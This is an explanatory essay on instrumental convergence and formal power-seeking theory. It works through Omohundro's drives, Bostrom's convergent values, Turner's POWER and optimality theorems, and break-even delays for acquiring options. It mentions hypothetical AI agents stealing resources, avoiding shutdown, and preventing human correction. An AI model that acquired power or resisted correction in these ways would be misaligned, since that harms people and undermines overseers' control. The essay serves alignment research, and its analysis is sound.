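# When acquiring options and resources is not worth the detour for a goal-directed agent

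## Why agents are expected to seek resources, and what a detour costs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate, or instrumental, goal because it helps with something else. For example, money and time are useful both to a person trying to cure a disease and to one trying to build a cathedral. Many writers on artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to machines and expect capable AI systems to gather resources and keep their options open almost regardless of what their designers built them to do.

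However, an agent that collects money, tools or access before it turns to its goal uses up time and effort, and the attempt can fail. If the goal is within easy reach, the agent may do better to pursue it directly. The two writers who framed the thesis both allowed for this, but neither worked out in general when the detour is worthwhile.

### The thesis as first stated

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

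Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot needs computing power to run its search and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both. Because its goal gives it no reason not to steal, it may break into computers or rob banks to get them.

Omohundro says less about the time and resources a detour takes, and most of what he says favours acquiring things early. Resources that arrive sooner can be used for longer, and the first to reach them can keep others away. Making a system more efficient uses resources once and then saves them for the rest of the system's life. Both arguments depend on how much of that life is left. A chess robot with one game left to play gains nothing from a better search algorithm that takes it a month to write. Omohundro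 did allow for such limits in the 2008 talk, where he expected a self-improving system to remove its own irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

He also proposed a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources among its parts so that the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to expected success. Omohundro applies this to parts such as memory, processors and sense organs. It extends naturally to dividing time between gathering resources and pursuing the goal. The chess robot should stop raising money once another hour of it would add less to expected success than an hour of playing chess.

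The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses whether the usefulness of such values implies that many agents are likely to pursue them.

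Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, but not for all of them. For each candidate instrumental goal, he discusses many cases in which an agent should not pursue it. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, then takes up storage and processing, so an agent that can ask a reliable expert may prefer to know less. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain because it has little further use for it.

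Technology also takes resources to obtain, work to learn, and effort to fit in with what the agent already uses. In Bostrom's account, even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, or because it cares too little about the distant future for the investment to seem worthwhile.

Bostrom's boldest argument about resources depends on how little effort it could take to acquire them. He imagines an agent that can build self-reproducing space probes. Launching one successful probe would gain it a large part of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if the extra matter adds only slightly to the agent's success. An agent without such technology, Bostrom adds, may often find it "not cost-effective to invest any present resources" in acquiring more. The same may hold for an agent among rivals of similar strength, especially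 one that starts late and finds the accessible resources already taken. His case for unlimited acquisition therefore applies to an unopposed superintelligence that can gain more resources with almost no further effort. An AI agent that works on a budget, among people and other systems that hold most of what it could use, is closer to the agents for which he says acquiring more may not be worthwhile.

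Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither writer made much explicit use of the idea of power. Later authors did, treating survival, resources, information and open choices as forms of power, or the ability to get what one wants.

### A small model of choice over time

A direct route and a roundabout one are easier to compare in a model where both have a definite value. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove theorems about how often keeping choices open is the best course.

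A robot starts in the lobby of a building. One door leads straight into a reading room. Across the lobby is a desk where the robot can pick up a keycard. With the card, it can go from the desk to the reading room, a workshop or a laboratory. Once it enters any of these rooms, it stays there.

The model's five *states* are the lobby, the desk and the three rooms. In each state the robot has one or more *actions*, and each action has some chance of leading to each state. In the lobby, it can head for the reading room or for the desk. For simplicity, every move here succeeds. If the robot's wheels slipped one time in five, heading for the desk would take it there with chance 0.8 and leave it in the lobby with chance 0.2. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state.

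The model represents a goal as a *reward function*, which attaches a number to every state. The robot collects that number for each step it spends there. A robot that cares only about being in the reading room gets 1 per step in that room and 0 everywhere else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The model compares policies using a *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives after three steps is worth γ³ now. An agent is patient when γ is near 1 and cares about little beyond its next step when γ is near 0. An *optimal policy* yields the largest expected total of discounted reward.

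The sums are short. If the robot goes straight to the reading room, it collects its first reward after one step and one more at every step from then on, for a total of

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

If the robot stops at the desk first, every reward arrives one step later and the total is γ²/(1 − γ). The card opens two more doors, but the robot has no use for either. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 9 and the route by the desk 8.1. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 99 and 98.01. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from a tenth of the total to a hundredth, but the detour does not become a gain at any γ below 1.

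If the reward is in the workshop instead, the robot can reach it only with the card, so the route by the desk is worth 8.1 and the door to the reading room is worth nothing. The same is true if the reward is in the laboratory. The desk is therefore the right first stop for two of the three goals of being in a particular room, but that is a poor guide for a robot whose goal is the reading room. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the same point with the example of an oak tree. If the tree is precious to you, it doesn't matter that cutting it down for wood would serve most of the goals you might have had.

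### Useful, and still not worth fetching

An *option* is an outcome or course of action that the agent can still reach. At the desk, the robot can choose among three rooms, but once it is inside the reading room it can only stay. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning use "option" to mean a packaged routine, such as "go through the door", that bundles many small movements into one choice. "Multi-step skill" is a less confusing name for such a routine. A robot locked in a cupboard can have many multi-step skills and very few options.

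A *general-purpose resource* is something that helps with many different goals, such as money, energy, computing power or access rights. The keycard is a small-scale example. A *detour* is a route that first acquires such a resource, or a wider set of options, when a more direct route to the goal exists. For the robot whose goal is the workshop, going to the desk is not a detour, because the desk is on the only path there. Similarly, if an agent picks up a key because it needs to open a locked door, that is not evidence that it tends to collect keys in general.

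If an agent could get more options without giving anything up, having them would never leave it worse off, because it could ignore the ones it didn't want. Bostrom notes that in the standard formal models, information likewise never has negative value, though it has zero value if it will not change any decision. Outside such models, an agent usually has to give something up to get more options or information. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the value of a resource as depending on what else the agent could do and on what it takes to get and use the resource.

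A resource can be useful for a goal and still not be worth fetching. The detour should be compared with the best direct route, not with doing nothing. In Arbital's example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than staying at home, but it isn't worth doing when another seller offers a ticket for $400.

The entry also contains an argument on the other side. When a strategy is as broad as "acquire resources at some point", it is hard to think of a rival that does better for most goals by never acquiring any. An alternative is likely to do better only when the strategy is more specific, such as mining with pickaxes. This seems right, so examples like the keycard don't refute the broad thesis for agents with large goals and long futures. But an agent in the middle of a task usually has to decide whether a particular resource is worth the detour, not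 whether to ever gather resources, and the broad thesis is little help with that decision.

### Five costs

The most obvious drawback of a detour is that it delays the agent's goal, and every reward that follows counts for less because it comes later. The size of this loss depends on how long the agent waits between spending resources on an acquisition and benefiting from it. Discounting does not count against an acquisition merely because it lies far in the future. Bostrom shows this in a note on space expansion: discounting shrinks the value of the resources needed to launch one more probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the value of the return.

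The agent also uses up resources to get new ones. It burns fuel to reach more fuel and pays fees to open an account. Storing a new resource, maintaining it and learning to use it often take further resources and effort. An MDP can represent these losses as negative rewards or as states in which the agent has fewer resources left.

A detour also adds points where the plan can fail. If the robot breaks down on its way to the desk, it gets neither the card nor to the reading room, which it would already have reached by going straight there. Some of this risk comes from other parties, who may have claims on the resource or object to the agent taking it. Sienicki and Sienicki mention the responses that acquisition can provoke as one way real options differ from free ones. The model accounts for all these risks in the probabilities attached to each action.

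A route that opens some options can close others. Suppose someone locks the reading room for the day while the robot is at the desk, and the card does not open that door. The robot can now enter the workshop and the laboratory, which gives it more options than it would have had inside the reading room, but it has lost the only one it valued. The same happens when an agent spends money on equipment and then cannot pay for something else. Counting options does not reveal this loss, because each option counts the same whether or not the agent values it.

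The fifth cost is planning, which includes the time and computation needed to work out a longer route and carry it through, and the errors that accumulate as steps are added. The standard model includes the other four costs but not this one, because it defines an optimal policy as the best one available, however hard that policy is to find. For real agents, thinking takes effort. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a shrewd bookmaker could arrange a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. If the agent never expects to meet such a bookmaker, it may sensibly avoid the effort of repairing its beliefs.

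## A proof that the state with more power can be out of the way

In the building with the keycard, the desk leaves the robot with more options than the reading room does, and it is also the right first stop for two of the three goals. But the move that leaves an agent able to do more is not always better for most goals, as the example of a student choosing a career shows. Alexander Turner, who developed a mathematical theory of power-seeking as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had hoped to prove something close to a rule that it always is.

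### POWER and optimality probability

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, turned the ability to achieve goals in general into a number. Place an agent in a state s, draw its goal at random, and let it follow the best policy for that goal. Its total discounted reward is the optimal value of s for that goal. The average over all goals is V(s, γ), the average optimal value, and POWER is a rescaled version of it:

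POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (V(s, γ) − E[R(s)])

The formula subtracts E[R(s)], the average reward of the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. Dividing by γ makes up for the one-step wait before the next reward, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. POWER assumes an agent that always finds the best policy, though Turner also defines a version for agents that do not.

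In most of Turner's examples, each state's reward is an independent draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A robot in the reading room can only stay there, so that room's POWER is 1/2. At the desk it can pick the best of three rooms, which gives the desk a POWER of 3/4.

An older measure, empowerment, comes closer than POWER to counting options. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Turner objects that somebody has to choose the number of steps, and that two states can have the same count even though an agent in one of them has more control over what happens along the way. POWER avoids both problems because it depends on what the agent could achieve with its options.

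Optimality probability is a measure of actions instead of states:

P(s, a, γ) = the chance that action a is optimal in state s for a randomly drawn goal

Suppose that only the three rooms carry reward. Let R be the reward of the reading room and M the higher reward of the other two. From the lobby, the direct route is best when R is at least γM. Since M averages 2/3, this happens with probability 1 − 2γ/3, so the desk is the best first stop with probability 2γ/3. That is 60 per cent of goals at γ = 0.9, and the share approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1. For a patient robot in this building, then, the desk ranks first under both measures.

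### College or trade school

In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) described a case where the measures conflict. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested the example. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, say law and teaching, or go to trade school, which leads to a third, say carpentry. The student can still go to college after trade school, but cannot go to trade school after college.

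Suppose that only the careers carry reward and that each lasts forever. Let C be the reward of carpentry and M the higher of the rewards for law and teaching. A student at college gets M from the next step on, so college has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. A student at trade school can get C from the next step on, or M one step later. The POWER of trade school is therefore the average of the larger of C and γM, which is 1/2 + γ²/4. This is 0.745 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, so trade school has more POWER than college for a patient student.

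Now consider the first move of a student who already knows the three rewards. There are three sensible plans:

- college, then the better college career, worth γ²M/(1 − γ)
- trade school, then carpentry, worth γ²C/(1 − γ)
- trade school, then college, then the better college career, worth γ³M/(1 − γ)

Reaching college through trade school is worth only γ times as much as going straight there, so it is never the best plan. Trade school is the best first move only if carpentry has a higher reward than both law and teaching. The three careers are equally likely to have the highest reward, so this is true for one-third of goals. For the other two-thirds, going straight to college is best at every γ between 0 and 1. Turner writes that sometimes "states with high power are just too out-of-the-way".

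The measures differ because POWER depends on how much reward is at stake for each goal, while optimality probability counts each goal equally. When carpentry is the best career, its reward averages 3/4 and the better college career averages 1/2, so students with such goals gain an average of 1/4 per step from having access to trade school. They make up a third of all students, which makes the average gain across all students 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. The other students lose one step by going to trade school first. At γ = 0.99 that is one per cent of what they would have had, and its effect on the average approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The minority's gain therefore outweighs the majority's loss in POWER, even though the majority does better by going straight to college.

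POWER would be the right measure for a student who had to enrol before finding out which career suits them. With γ = 0.99, such a student should go to trade school first, because keeping all three careers open is worth the expected delay. But the argument about power-seeking assumes agents that already have goals, and for an agent that knows its goal, the average over all the goals it might have had is irrelevant.

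The example also depends on later reward counting for less than earlier reward, however slightly. Suppose the student cares only about the average reward per step over an endless career. A year or two at trade school then doesn't change the average, so going there first is among the best plans for every goal, while going to college first is among the best for only two-thirds of them. With any γ below 1, the detour is worse than the direct route, and trade school is an optimal first move for only one-third of goals. When Turner writes POWER or optimality probability "at γ = 1", he means the limit as γ approaches 1, so delay still decides between routes that end in the same place.

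### Turner's correction and Proposition B.1

Turner published the careers example to correct himself. In an earlier post, he had presented a theorem as showing that optimal agents tend to seek power. The theorem relates how much a set of paths contributes to a state's POWER to how often the set contains the optimal path. Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that calculating this contribution requires already knowing how often the paths are optimal, so the theorem cannot predict from POWER alone where agents will go. Turner conceded that the result was "a bit tautological" and softened the earlier post.

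He also gave up on a theorem that would let people predict an agent's destination just by finding the state with the most resources or power. The best course depends on where the agent starts. He still thought there was a good chance of a fully general theorem for agents "starting from a given state".

Kosoy proposed a different reason for seeking power. In a large random network, a state with paths to most other states will probably keep most of those paths if a few connections turn out to be missing. Going to a well-connected state could protect an agent against errors in its map, even when the map shows a shorter route. This is a conjecture about typical environments. The careers example doesn't test it because the student knows the map exactly.

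No general theorem followed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner later wrote with Shah and others, has an appendix section called "Seeking POWER can be a detour". According to Proposition B.1, one action can lead to more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. The proof uses an agent that can go north to a state s₂ or northeast to a state s₃. From s₂, the agent has every option for where to settle that it has from s₃, and at least one more. In the limit as γ approaches 1, s₂ has a POWER of 3/4 and s₃ has 2/3, but going north is optimal for one-third of goals and going northeast for two-thirds. The careers example has the same numbers, with trade school corresponding to going north.

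The printed proof gives every state its own random reward, including the states the agent only passes through. But on the careers map, the shares of one-third and two-thirds are right only if the schools have no reward. If trade school has a reward, a student heading for a college career can swap one step of that career for one step at trade school. For a very patient student, the swap is worthwhile when trade school has a higher reward than all three careers, which happens a quarter of the time. The share of goals for which it is better to go to trade school first then rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the two moves tie. The proposition still holds, because it needs only one distribution of goals on which the measures disagree, and rewarding only the careers provides one. But the size of the disagreement depends on the rewards along the detour as well as its length.

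### What "most goals" means in the theorems

The main theorems of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* do not require rewards to be uniform or independent. Turner and his co-authors group any reward function into a family with all its permutations, which are the ways of swapping rewards among states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions compared with another if, in every such family, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. An even split satisfies this definition, but the theorems come with an extra condition that rules out an even split in every family.

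A simple family of reward functions puts a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 everywhere else. The careers map has six states, so this family has six members. If the reward is on the starting state, the student's first move makes no difference. If it is on trade school or carpentry, the student should go to trade school first. If it is on college, law or teaching, the student should go straight to college. College is the better first move in three cases and trade school in two, so going to trade school first is not optimal for most of these reward functions. Yet trade school has more POWER than college for most of them in the patient limit, because it leads to every career that college does and one more.

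Proposition B.4 states that an action can tend to lead to more POWER without tending to be optimal. This rules out the unconditional theorem Turner had hoped for in 2019. The count of six also proves the proposition without relying on the shares in the printed proof.

A count over permutations gives every version of a goal the same weight, whether or not anyone would build a system with that goal. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that agents seek power, but has a more basic doubt about whether it helps predict what an agent will do, because options cannot always be ranked by power.

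### Why the theorems suit forks better than detours

Proposition 6.9 is the paper's result about keeping options open. It compares two actions in the same state and mainly requires that the courses of events available after the wider action include a copy of those available after the narrower one. They include a copy if swapping some states in pairs turns every course of events after the narrower action into one that can follow the wider action, step for step. In that case, the wider action is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them. The wider action also leads to more POWER for most reward functions, provided that the agent cannot return to its starting point after the narrower action.

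Proposition 6.9 holds for every discount rate because it requires the copy to match the original in timing too. That requirement also keeps it from applying to the careers example. College leads to two careers on the next step, while trade school leads to only one on the next step and to the others a step later, so no swap makes the timing match. A detour usually fails the requirement because it delays the outcomes that the direct route offers.

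Theorem 6.13 does not require the timing to match, but it applies only to agents that care about average reward in the long run. It concerns recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time an agent spends in each state once its behaviour has settled. Working as a carpenter for ever is one example, and alternating for ever between two states can be another. Suppose one set of these distributions contains a copy of a second set, and the other distributions worth considering share no states with either. Then for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward will end up in the larger set rather than the smaller.

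Law and teaching together form a larger set than carpentry, so for most reward functions such a student ends up in a college career. The theorem does not determine whether the student goes to trade school on the way. Turner and his co-authors warn that it identifies where agents tend to end up, not the actions they take to get there. In their example, a robot can idle in the centre of a room. The theorem implies that the robot will tend not to stay there for ever, but it may well cross that spot.

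The situation is different when two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and the agent can never cross from one side to the other, because choosing an outcome then also determines the first action. Turner's 2019 paper includes a small example in which every state has a uniform random reward. One branch leads straight to a single lasting outcome, and the other leads through an intermediate state to a choice of two. The branch with two outcomes is best for (3 + γ)/6 of goals, which is barely more than half for an agent that cares about almost nothing beyond its next step and approaches two-thirds for a patient one. The branch with more options is best for more goals here because no outcome is available on both sides.

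Turner and his co-authors think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, loses every future in which the vase is whole. Their most important case is shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can never leave. They show that for most reward functions, an agent maximising average reward avoids shutdown if it can reach other lasting outcomes. Staying switched on is not a detour for such an agent, because every other outcome requires it.

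Collecting money or computing power before starting a task is often closer to the careers example, since the agent could have started without it. The paper conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. This may be true in many environments, but Proposition B.4 shows that it does not follow from the resources giving the agent more POWER.

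### Keeping options is not the same as using them

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, a state an agent can reach with certainty never has more POWER than the state it started from. In a deterministic environment, the new state has less POWER exactly when the move puts some final outcome worth having out of reach. This makes POWER look less like something an agent accumulates. An agent that can stay where it is therefore has no surer way to preserve its POWER than to stay there.

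In the keycard example, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the lobby's POWER approaches 3/4, the same as the desk's, because the robot can always go and fetch the card. A less patient robot gains from already having the card because it can enter the workshop or the laboratory sooner. With rewards only in the rooms, the lobby's POWER is 1/2 + γ²/4, so at γ = 0.9, walking to the desk raises the robot's POWER from about 0.70 to 0.75.

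The result holds only when each action has a certain outcome. If an action leads to a strong position half the time and to a weak one otherwise, the starting state's POWER is between the two, and an agent that gets lucky gains POWER. The thesis also covers environments in which an agent can get from every state to every other. As the agent becomes more patient, the POWER of all these states approaches the same value, however many immediate choices each one offers. For a sufficiently patient agent, only losses that the agent cannot undo reduce POWER.

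But a robot that stays in the lobby to preserve its POWER never gets the reward of any room, just as a student who puts off choosing a career forever never gets the benefits of one. Unless an agent's goal is to be where it already is, it must eventually give up options to achieve it, and an optimal policy will usually do so sooner when the direct route is short.

### Agents that do not choose the best option

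All of these theorems assume optimal agents, but real agents make mistakes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision-making procedure that takes a goal or other setting as input is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever an input makes it favour the first set, some permutation of that input makes it favour the second. If each such input has n permuted versions that favour the second set, and no two inputs share a permuted version, then at least n times as many inputs favour the second set as the first.

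Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires surviving. An agent that seeks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that are only more likely to choose better outcomes, and for agents that pick the best of a few random candidates. The result does not cover a player that goes left regardless of its goal, because that player is not retargetable.

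This answers the objection that only perfect agents would favour the larger set, but it does not show whether an agent would take a detour. Retargetability concerns which of two sets an agent's choice falls in, so the prediction depends on what the sets contain. The careers example has three final careers and five complete routes, three of which begin at trade school. A student who picked a career at random and took the shortest route to it would start at college two times in three, but one who picked a route at random would start at trade school three times in five.

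Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar distinction between choosing actions and choosing outcomes in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first moves. If four of them led to death, an agent choosing among moves would tend to die, while an agent choosing among final outcomes would tend to take the one safe move. They consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice, because people want AI systems that they can direct towards a result. A system that is good at reaching whichever result they pick is like the student who chooses a career and then takes the shortest route to it.

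## How much delay extra options are worth

An agent can gain from a new option in two situations. First, it may not yet know what it will want or need, so a longer list of options is more likely to include something good. For example, a student has reason to keep several careers open until they know which is best. Second, it may know what it wants but be unable to get it, or anything nearly as good, without the new option. The delay worth accepting is calculated differently in each situation, and the results can differ by many steps.

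### Options for an agent that is unsure

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose among "opportunity sets", from which they will later pick a single item. Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for next week, and one serves only fish, one only steak, and one both. Someone sure to want fish has no reason to prefer the third restaurant to the first, but someone who strictly prefers the third to each of the others must see some value in choosing later. Kreps proved that such preferences can be represented "as if" the person were uncertain about their future tastes.

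An agent can be unsure about its future circumstances as well as its tastes. Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, which are circumstances a person cannot list in advance. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) built on that interpretation. It suits general-purpose resources well, because someone who can't name every future need may be better off keeping money than buying specific tools.

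These theorems explain why an agent might give something up for flexibility, but not how much it should give up. Real options theory calculates the value of flexibility. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, treat a firm's chance to invest as an option with a value of its own, because the firm can wait for better information before making an irreversible decision.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will immediately start producing one widget a year, forever, and the firm cannot reverse the investment. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, which leaves a profit of $300.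 If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is worth $386 today, so the flexibility to decide next year is worth $86.

All of that value comes from learning about the price before building. If the price were certain to stay at $100, waiting a year would reduce the profit from $300 to $273. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

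Pindyck's numbers also yield a break-even delay. Suppose the price stays at $100 for several years before it moves. Waiting for the news is then worth $425 divided by 1.1 for each year of delay, which is $319 after three years and $290 after four. The firm should wait up to three years for the news rather than invest now. The delay can be long in other cases too. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) found, in simulations with reasonable values, that it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

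Option value can be a reason to delay an acquisition. In the factory example, the value of flexibility is a reason not to buy the factory yet. Uncertainty is a reason to seek resources that are useful in many ways and to hold on to them.

### The break-even delay before the goal is known

The same kind of calculation applies when an agent has to travel to get more options. Suppose the agent can take a direct route to a place where it can choose among n outcomes, or a detour that arrives k steps later at a place with the same n outcomes and m more. The outcomes' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent receives nothing on the way, and once it chooses an outcome, it receives that outcome's value at every step forever.

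Consider an agent that has to commit to a route now and will find out what each outcome is worth to it only on arrival. Since the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), as in the calculation of POWER, and the detour delays everything by k steps, the agent should take the detour when

γᵏ × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) > n/(n + 1).

Solving for k gives the break-even delay:

k = ln[(n + m)(n + 1) / (n(n + m + 1))] / (−ln γ), rounded down to a whole step.

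If the direct route offers two outcomes and the detour adds eight more, the direct route is worth an average of 2/3 per step and the detour 10/11, or about 36 per cent more, before accounting for the delay. At γ = 0.99, the agent should accept up to 30 extra steps to get the larger choice. The limit is only 2 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 310 at γ = 0.999.

This is a case of a rule that *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies to problems in biology, economics and machine learning. An agent should wait as long as its reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. Here the discount rate is −ln γ, or about 1 per cent per step at γ = 0.99. The value of the agent's best choice grows slightly faster than that on average over a detour of 30 steps, but slightly slower over 31.

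In this model, extra outcomes can justify only a limited delay, because no outcome is worth more than 1. Even if the detour led to infinitely many outcomes, an agent with two outcomes on the direct route should accept at most 40 extra steps at γ = 0.99. With ten outcomes on the direct route, the limit is 9 steps, because the best of ten is close to the maximum.

The rule also determines how long an agent should keep collecting options if each step brings one more. Going from N options to N + 1 multiplies the average value of the best one by 1 + 1/(N(N + 2)). The step is worthwhile if this factor is greater than 1/γ, or equivalently if (N + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent should stop at nine options, and a tenth would leave it no better or worse off. At γ = 0.9, it should stop at three, and at γ = 0.999, at 31. Making an agent ten times as patient only roughly triples the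 number of options worth collecting.

### The break-even delay when the goal is known

An agent that knows its goal can compare the best outcome on each route. Only the m new outcomes can justify the detour, since the agent can reach the other n sooner by going directly. If the best direct outcome is worth D and the best new one is worth E, the detour is better when γᵏE is greater than D. At γ = 0.99, an agent with D = 0.1 and E = 0.9 should accept a delay of up to 218 steps. With D = 0.9 and E = 0.95, the limit is 5 steps. If the best outcome is on the direct route, the agent should not take the detour.

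The share of goals that favour the detour follows from the same comparison. For a given E, the detour is better if all n direct outcomes are worth less than γᵏE. Since the values are uniform and independent, this has probability (γᵏE)ⁿ. The average of Eⁿ, when E is the best of m draws, is m/(n + m). The share of goals for which the detour is better is therefore

γᵏⁿ × m/(n + m).

The delay appears in this formula with the exponent kn because each direct outcome is another chance that something nearby is good enough. The formula reproduces the careers example from the last section. Law and teaching are the two direct outcomes and carpentry is the one new outcome, so n = 2 and m = 1. Going to trade school first does not delay carpentry, so k = 0, and the formula gives one-third.

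With two direct outcomes, eight new ones and γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.667 to an agent that doesn't yet know its goal.

| Extra steps | Value of the detour if the goal is unknown | Share of known goals that favour the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 78.4% |
| 10 | 0.822 | 65.4% |
| 23 | 0.721 | 50.4% |
| 24 | 0.714 | 49.4% |
| 30 | 0.672 | 43.8% |
| 31 | 0.666 | 42.9% |
| 50 | 0.550 | 29.3% |

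When an agent knows its goal, the detour is worth taking for most goals only up to 23 steps. An agent that has yet to learn its goal should take the detour up to 30 steps. Between 24 and 30 steps, the direct route is better for most of the goals it might turn out to have, but, as in the careers example, the gains for the minority of goals outweigh the losses for the majority. The gap between the two limits closes for impatient agents, and at γ = 0.9 both are 2 steps.

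The two calculations can give different answers even for short detours. Suppose the direct route offers ten outcomes and a detour of one extra step adds five more. At γ = 0.99, an agent unsure of its goal should take the detour, and should still take it if it were three extra steps. But if the agent knows its goal, only 30 per cent of possible goals favour the detour. Under the formula, most goals favour a detour only if it adds more outcomes than the direct route has, however patient the agent is.

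Turner writes in his thesis that as the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of an agent's possible settings lead to power-seeking. In this model, the share of goals favouring the detour also rises with m, but the delay keeps it below γᵏⁿ. With two direct outcomes and γ = 0.99, a detour of 35 steps or more is worse for most goals no matter how many new outcomes it offers.

Someone predicting what an AI system will do should use the share if the system knows its own goal, even if the observer doesn't. The other formula is for an agent that doesn't know its own goal. Neither formula fits an agent that knows its goal but not how to achieve it. Pindyck's firm, for example, knows it wants profit and still gains from keeping its options open.

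Tannira and Bettencourt give another example, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays a known amount each time. The other pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and a single try reveals which. Suppose the safe machine pays 0.5 and the risky one has a 10 per cent chance of being good. Trying the risky machine loses 0.4 on average on that turn, but gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 on every later turn, or 0.05 per turn on average. At γ = 0.9, those later gains are worth 0.45 in total, so the agent should try it. The break-even γ is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detour to learn something can therefore be worthwhile for an agent with a fixed goal, if it has enough time left to use what it learns.

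### When the goal arrives later

The break-even formula for an unsure agent assumes that the agent could have used the direct route as soon as it arrived, which is often not the case. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an AI assistant that does not know its true reward function until a human reveals it. The paper's everyday example is an Uber driver who has no customer yet and drives to a spot near many likely customers.

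They prove that the assistant's expected return has two parts. One is the average reward it collects before it learns the goal, and the other is its POWER when it learns the goal, discounted for the time that has passed. If every state has the same average reward, the assistant should simply maximise the discounted POWER.

The assistant's actions do not affect when the human reveals the goal, so a detour that ends before then delays nothing. In the example with two direct outcomes and eight new ones, suppose the agent will learn its goal five steps after it would have arrived by the direct route. The agent then loses nothing during the first five steps of the detour, and the break-even delay at γ = 0.99 rises from 30 to 35. This is a good argument for gathering general-purpose resources during idle time, but it assumes that the agent cannot influence when people correct it. Turner and his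 co-authors warn that an agent might prevent correction so that it can keep pursuing its present objective.

Long preparation is worth less when the agent could learn its goal at any moment. If it has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, it should prepare as if its discount rate were (1 − p)γ and its reward in each state combined the average reward there with the average optimal value. With γ = 0.99 and a 10 per cent chance per step, the effective discount rate is 0.891. An agent that expects to learn its goal soon should therefore stay close to the things it is likely to need.

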